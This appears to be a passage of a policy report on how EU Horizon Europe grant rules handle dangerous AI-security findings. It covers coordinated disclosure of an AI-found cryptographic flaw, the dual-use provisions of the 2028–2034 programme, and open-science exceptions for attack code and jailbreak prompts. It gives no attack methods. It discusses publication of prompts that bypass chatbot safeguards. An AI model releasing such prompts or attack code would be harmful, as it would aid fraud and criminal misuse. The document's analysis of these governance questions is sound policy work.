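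3. The authority could have passed the warning to other EU bodies. The model agreement lets it share a project's sensitive information with outsiders only to carry out the agreement or protect the EU's financial interests, so it might have needed the consortium's consent to alert a national cyber agency or a browser company.
4. The consortium could have stayed silent in public, because the rules never oblige researchers to write a paper. It would have needed an amendment to drop any public deliverable that described the attack.

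The second step would probably be the slowest, because the Commission would have to find cleared people who understood the mathematics. Until it acted, the most sensitive file in the programme might be on a doctoral student's laptop. A sensible team would disconnect that laptop and call its national cyber agency on the first day. The model agreement does not seem to forbid this as long as nobody has restricted the finding.

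Officials could have classified the method and still published a warning to change to new standards, because that advice does not reveal how to break the old ones. Vague warnings have drawbacks, however. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that a week of conflicting messages had unsettled markets before the companies and the US government coordinated their statements.

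### Coordinated disclosure

Anthropic's handling of HAWK was an example of coordinated vulnerability disclosure. In this process, the finder privately tells whoever can fix the problem, the two sides agree on a deadline, and the finder publishes once a fix is ready or the deadline passes. In software, the deadline is often about 90 days.

The December weaknesses fit this model poorly. No single company can repair a flaw in the mathematics, and replacing the affected cryptography takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems several years from now, and even after bringing the work forward they expect to finish only in the first half of 2027. A government can coordinate the response to such a flaw better than the finder can, but it may also want to keep the method secret for its own intelligence agencies to use.

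The EU's model grant agreement neither requires coordinated disclosure nor sets out a procedure for it. Its articles on security, ethics, reporting and publicity contain no duty to warn the maker of a vulnerable system, but they allow a warning if the finding is unrestricted. Partners must give each other 15 days' notice before dissemination, which the agreement defines as public disclosure, so a private message to the maker of the hospital system would not need notice.

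A SEN label applied for security reasons makes this harder, because the project can name outside recipients in advance only if it guesses whose product will turn out to be vulnerable. The consortium in the example might have listed six model developers but not a company that makes hospital booking software.

### Whether the later rules protect

A defender of the procedure can point out that its duties are contractual and that the authority can enforce them by withholding money. A researcher who finds something alarming can write to a project officer, or to DG HOME's mailbox for questions about the security appraisal, whereas a scientist with no grant might not know whom to call. The Commission can keep a restricted report from publication for years and reopen the decision when the danger has passed. It can also act against a partner that wants to publish over the others' objections. By contrast,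 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their findings voluntarily, and a less careful company could have posted them online.

The objections to these powers are that they depend on a prediction made before the research, that they rely on partners reporting themselves, and that they are slow. Claude Mythos Preview needed 60 hours to find and check the HAWK attack, and the official limit of 45 days is 18 times as long. Partners can choose to withhold a result immediately, so the time limits need not cause a leak. But in that case their restraint protects the result, and the rules only confirm it afterwards.

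The objections seem stronger for projects without a security section, which are the great majority. For projects that have one, the powers are substantial, but the need for approval can delay the most important warning. The Commission could fix much of this by adding one clause to every grant agreement. The clause would require partners to report any result that could cause serious harm, during the project or afterwards, and give them standing permission to warn the maker of an affected system and a national cyber agency without waiting for a reply.

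## The 2028–2034 programme and dual-use research

The current programme publishes its last calls in 2027. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a successor, also called Horizon Europe, with €175 billion for 2028–2034. The proposal drops the rule that research must focus exclusively on civil applications. It also has no equivalent of Article 20, the legal basis for today's security check, although member state governments want to restore a version of it. Parliament and the Council must agree on a common text before any of this becomes law.

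### From the white paper to the proposal

The Commission reopened the question of military uses on 24 January 2024 with a white paper that set out three options for discussion before any law. The paper was part of an economic security package, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to strengthen promotion of dual-use technologies*. The first option was to keep the existing programmes and improve the links between civil and defence research. The second was to remove the civil-only rule from selected parts of the next Horizon Europe, and the third was to create a separate fund for research with dual-use potential.

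Early reactions were cautious. The League of European Research Universities (LERU) did not want the programme to promote military research openly, but it warned against avoiding a field just because armies might use the results. It asked for an ethical assessment of the risk of military misuse, and for researchers to remain able to prevent military applications as far as possible. One national diplomat saw no sign that their government would drop its objection to dual-use research, according to Science|Business' *EU Commission launches bid to expand funding of dual-use research*.

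The first legal change affected companies rather than universities. On 22 April 2025 the Commission published a draft regulation that would let the European Innovation Council (EIC), the part of Horizon Europe that backs start-ups, fund dual-use technology (Science|Business, *MEPs' vote reinforces push for a standalone FP10*). In a report summarised by the European Parliament, a committee asked for "controlled support" for such research. Parliament adopted its position on 16 December (text reproduced in Council of the EU, *Incentivising defence-related investments in the EU budget*, 2025). The exceptions for the EIC Accelerator and for investment in growing defence companies became law that month.

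In June 2026 the EU launched a €100 million call for defence companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026). That is nearly as much as the combined budget of the five Cluster 3 topics on AI and security for 2021–2027.

Meanwhile, two expert reports prepared the ground for a wider change. One of them, the European Commission's *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments*, by a group of outside advisers, recommended "dual use by design", which means planning for civil and military uses from the start of a project. SwissCore's *Future R&I Programmes* noted that both reports appeared a few weeks before the Commission's budget plans.

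The proposal went further than the white paper's second option. The Commission had earlier suggested exempting only the EIC from the civil-only rule. On 17 July 2025, the day after the proposal came out, research commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva confirmed that dual-use projects could receive support across the whole programme, according to Science|Business' *Parliament divided over dual use next EU research programme*.

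### The proposal beside the current law

The table compares the 2021 regulation with the Commission's corrected proposal, COM(2025) 543 final/2, and the negotiating text in the Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026). The European Competitiveness Fund is a separate proposed fund for industry, technology and defence.

| Subject | 2021 regulation | Commission, July 2025 | Council, June 2026 |
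|---|---|---|---|
| Civil and dual-use research | Exclusively civil (Article 7), with an EIC exception since 2025 | No civil-only rule | "Dual-use by design", with dedicated calls (Article 5) |
| Defence innovation | EIC investment since 2025 | EIC support allowed (Article 16) | Allowed in specific calls, with a spending cap |
| Self-assessment and scrutiny | Where appropriate (Article 20) | No article | Where appropriate (Article 21a) |
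| Classified information | Article 20 | Competitiveness Fund rules (Article 20) | Same |
| Excluding participants | Article 22(5) | Competitiveness Fund rules and a bar on high-risk suppliers (Articles 20 and 21) | Adds limits on ownership and control, for exceptional reasons |
| Open science | Articles 14 and 39 | Articles 5 and 32 | Same basic principle (Article 5) |

The Commission's text says little about military research. The explanatory memorandum states that the programme "may support dual-use actions", but the articles neither define dual-use research nor limit it. Defence research would have its own programme under the Competitiveness Fund, exempt from the Horizon Europe rules. This suggests that the Commission does not want consortia to do purely military work with ordinary Horizon Europe grants. However, no article forbids such work, and the list of activities excluded from funding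 does not mention weapons.

The articles mention security scrutiny only once, in Article 26, which allows at most seven months from the deadline to the signing of a grant, and longer for proposals under scrutiny. The Commission therefore seems to expect the national experts to continue their work. It could probably also keep the questions on the application form, since it already sets them out in forms and guidance rather than in law. But applicants would no longer have an explicit legal duty to identify security issues, and the Commission would lose its explicit power to reject or end a project that breaks the security rules. It would have to rely on other laws, the conditions of each call and the grant agreement.

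The proposal would keep a separate article on ethics but weaken it. Every applicant currently completes the ethics table, but under Article 22 only applicants in procedures named in the work programme would have to provide an ethics self-assessment.

Article 20 of the proposal refers to Article 13 of the Competitiveness Fund regulation for the rules on classified and sensitive information. The Commission's detailed rules on clearances, storage and computers are in separate decisions, so they would still apply. But part of Horizon Europe's security law would depend on the negotiations on that regulation. Parliament is working on its own amendments to it, starting from Ehler and Nica (2026), *Draft report*.

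The same article applies the fund's rules on "EU preference", which let the Commission favour or require European participants. The proposal also bars high-risk suppliers, which are companies that the EU considers a security threat. The Commission issued a corrected English version to clarify this point. When a non-EU country joins the programme, the EU would weigh the security risks and could exclude it from some parts. Norway, other members of the European Economic Area and candidates for EU membership could not be excluded in this way.

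### Small changes to the open-science rules

The open-science articles have received little attention in the dispute over dual-use research, but their wording could matter more to an AI safety team than the end of the civil-only rule.

The 2021 regulation's exception for "security rules" may not cover a university whose grant has no security section. Article 32 of the proposal words the exception as "security concerns" instead. A team that found 300 prompts that still bypass a public chatbot's safeguards would plainly have a security concern, even if no official had restricted its work.

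The proposal also broadens the exceptions for data. The current text covers only the grant holders' own legitimate interests. The proposal refers to "legitimate interests, including commercial interests, or other constraints", without specifying whose interests count. The university could cite the interests of people whom criminals might defraud with the prompts.

At present, open access to data is the default, while the release of software and models is only recommended. The proposal requires partners to manage "research data in the action and other results" responsibly and ensure open access to them unless an exception applies. "Results" include almost anything a project produces, so this could make attack code and model weights open by default. The sentence is loosely drafted, so the Commission may not have intended this, and the grant agreement could narrow the requirement.

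If that reading is right, a team would need a reason to withhold attack code, whereas now it can withhold the code without explanation. The required plan would also cover all results rather than only data, so the team could record its reasons there. This would be an improvement if the team also had to explain in the plan why a release was safe.

### Where the negotiations stand

The Council agreed its partial position on 26 June 2026, as reported in ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on partial position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034* (2026). The position is partial because it leaves out everything that depends on the EU's next long-term budget, including the €175 billion. The cap on EIC spending for defence is still written as "X%".

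The Council's text is more detailed on dual-use research than the Commission's. Some calls would be exclusively for dual-use technologies, and dual-use projects could also win funding in open calls. EIC calls for defence innovation would be separate and follow priorities set under the Competitiveness Fund.

The governments also added a new article on research security, Article 21a. Under it, the Commission would provide procedures that include, "where appropriate", a security self-assessment and an initial security management plan from the applicant. The Commission or another funding body would review and scrutinise proposals that raise security issues, and projects that broke the rules could be rejected or terminated at any time. This would restore much of today's Article 20. The management plan could help AI projects if it required partners to decide early who should hear about a dangerous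 finding.

Parliament's position was harder to predict. Christian Ehler, of the centre-right European People's Party, and René Repasi, of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, are the two MEPs in charge of the files, and both have expressed doubts about dual-use research in the programme. Other members raised the subject when Zaharieva presented the proposal to the research committee in October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs express concerns about simplification and governance of ‘Horizon Europe’ 2028-2034 proposal*.

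Parliament as a whole has been more favourable. In September 2025, MEPs backed dual-use funding under the current programme, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs back measures to boost EU support for security and defence investments*. In March 2026, Parliament's defence committee voted by 29 to five, with one abstention, to exclude Turkey from the defence-related parts of the new programme, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cypriot MEP proposal to exclude Turkey from defence programme approved* (2026). In voting on who could take part, the committee accepted that the programme would have defence-related parts.

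According to the Council of the EU's covering note from June, Parliament's research committee planned to adopt its reports on 10 September 2026, and the full Parliament planned to vote on its negotiating position between 5 and 8 October. Talks between Parliament and the Council can begin only after that vote. The budget figures depend on a separate agreement among EU governments. The Commission wants the programme to start on 1 January 2028.

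### The case for admitting dual-use research

Supporters argue that Europe must stop separating civil and military research. Eszter Lakos, an MEP on both the research and defence committees, called dual use an "imperative" and argued that whoever wins the technological race will also dominate militarily. NATO's director of innovation, Nikos Loutas, said military programmes once drove breakthroughs but most innovation now comes from civilian companies and laboratories. He cited how quickly and cheaply dual-use technology had become battlefield equipment in the war in Ukraine.

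The Commission's advisers also argued that funding civil and military research together could give better value for money. If the EU pays one team to make a drone's vision system work in smoke for firefighters and another to solve the same problem for soldiers, it may pay twice for the same work. A single project could serve both, and the soldiers' requirements could shape the design before changes became expensive.

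In *A dual-use research & innovation framework for Europe* (2026), CESAER, which represents universities of science and technology, proposes placing projects on a spectrum from civil to defence. It accepts yes/no labels for legal questions such as export control, but considers them unsuitable for designing research programmes because, it argues, every advanced technology in a strategic field has some relevance to defence.

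A scale of relevance to defence fits AI robustness research well. A proof that an image classifier resists small changes to its input has some military value, and a tool that helps a drone ignore jamming has much more. But the scale would not measure the danger of misuse, since a jailbreak that helps fraud gangs could score low and still harm thousands of people.

Governments have moved towards supporting dual-use research. Ministers favoured dual-use projects with safeguards, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual use projects in Horizon Europe*. Austria's research minister, Eva-Maria Holzleitner, wanted caution and more research on preventing conflict. But by June 2026, Austria supported opening the programme to research with both civil and military applications, according to the Council of the EU's *Statement by the Republic of Austria* (2026).

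### The case against

Repasi warned that dual-use projects could bring confidentiality requirements, limits on researchers from non-EU countries and more bureaucracy. The European University Association (EUA), which has more than 900 members and affiliates, shares some of these concerns. The EUA's *Analysis of the Council of the EU's partial general approach on FP10* (2026) objects that the Council would allow dual-use work throughout the new programme, informally called FP10, and so put its civil character at risk. The association prefers clearly identified calls with strong safeguards, and strongly opposes defence-only projects in the EIC.

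The Guild, another university network, has a similar position. It wants defence research to stay outside the programme and dual-use calls to focus on technology that is closer to use, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). It also wants as few restrictions as possible on basic research.

Of these fears, the one about foreign partners has the most evidence from the current programme. The Commission already limits participation in most of Cluster 3's AI topics, even though none of them is allowed to have a military purpose. Calls designed for armed forces would probably be at least as strict, so a laboratory in the United States or Japan could be excluded from work it now helps to do.

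The worry about paperwork has weaker support, because civil security participants were the most satisfied group in the 2023 survey of grant winners. However, many of them probably had experience with restricted information.

More secrecy is likely in dedicated dual-use calls, but less certain elsewhere. Removing the civil-only rule does not classify any research, and a hospital AI project in an open call could publish as before. However, officials could become more cautious across the whole programme because any result might now have a planned military user. Separate calls, which the EUA prefers, would reduce that risk because researchers would know before applying which rules to expect.

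Separate calls would share a drawback with security flags, because teams that wanted to avoid restrictions could submit the same work to an open call and describe only its civil uses.

### Research security has a different aim

EU officials also use the term "research security", which mainly refers to protection against foreign interference and the unwanted transfer of knowledge, rather than to the security appraisal. On 23 May 2024, the Council adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security, which covers how governments, funders and universities manage the risks of international cooperation.

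Research security is meant to stop, for example, a visiting researcher from copying a university's unpublished attack code and sending it to a foreign army's laboratory. Its measures include checking partners and controlling access to sensitive work. The security appraisal is meant to prevent harm that involves no theft or interference, such as when the university publishes the same code and a ransomware gang downloads it.

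The Research Security Monitor of February 2026 and the planned European Research Area Act also deal mainly with research security. The European Research Area is the EU's plan for a single market in research, in which scientists, knowledge and technology can move freely. As that movement becomes easier, each country depends more on the others' precautions, so it makes sense to deal with foreign interference at EU level. Neither the Monitor nor the Act would replace an expert's judgement on whether a particular AI result is safe to publish.

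The Council's text for the new programme combines the two aims. It places self-assessment and scrutiny under the heading "research security", which it defines by three risks: harmful transfers of knowledge, malign influence on research, and the use of technology against EU values and fundamental rights. The definition gives military and intelligence use by non-EU countries as an example, which the current application form does not clearly cover, but omits ordinary crime and terrorism, which the form mentions.

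An official who followed the definition closely might therefore spend more time on an AI project's Chinese partner and less on whether its software could help a criminal gang in the EU. However, Article 21a also provides for checks on proposals "raising security issues", which is broad enough to include criminal misuse. Adding misuse of results by criminals and terrorists to the definition would remove any doubt that the checks cover it.

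### What would change for an AI safety project

Under either text, the invented Finnish, Czech and Portuguese consortium that tests language models for hacking skills could invite a defence ministry to help design the tests and plan from the start for the ministry to use the software. Today it could have a military partner, but only if the project had a civil aim. GuardAI, which works on attack-resistant AI for drones, could likewise have planned for use by both rescue services and armed forces.

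These partners could improve the research. A defence ministry may know which attacks hostile states already use, and it may have staff with security clearances. But it may also want to keep a newly discovered flaw secret in order to exploit it. An AI safety team would benefit from a written agreement, made before the project starts, that it may warn the maker of a vulnerable product.

The consortium would probably apply under the part of the programme linked to "Digital Leadership", for which the Commission proposed €16.9 billion. Another €6.4 billion would go to research on resilience, security, defence industry and space. The Commission wants the new programme to have fewer topics, with shorter descriptions and more freedom for applicants. That would make security flags harder to use, because each topic could cover even more varied projects than today.

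Applicants would also have less time to make security arrangements. They would still wait up to five months for their result, but would then have two months, rather than three, before the target date for signature. The exception for scrutiny protects the experts' time, but it would not help a team that discovered during grant preparation that it needed a restricted deliverable if nobody had referred its proposal to the experts.

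Much would stay the same. Neither text sets a threshold for misuse, and the Commission's does not require publication of how many proposals the experts examine. If the Commission keeps using its form, both texts would leave the first judgement largely to applicants. The Council added an introductory recital on AI, which covers the responsible use of AI in research and its effect on the quality of proposals. The recital does not cover hazardous findings about AI systems, even though the Commission lists "next generation AI" among the programme's possible flagship projects.

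The proposal keeps the 2021 regulation in force for current projects until they end. This would probably include projects from the Cluster 3 AI call that closes in September 2027. Some of these could run into the 2030s, so for several years two AI safety teams in the same laboratory might work under different rules on military use and publication.
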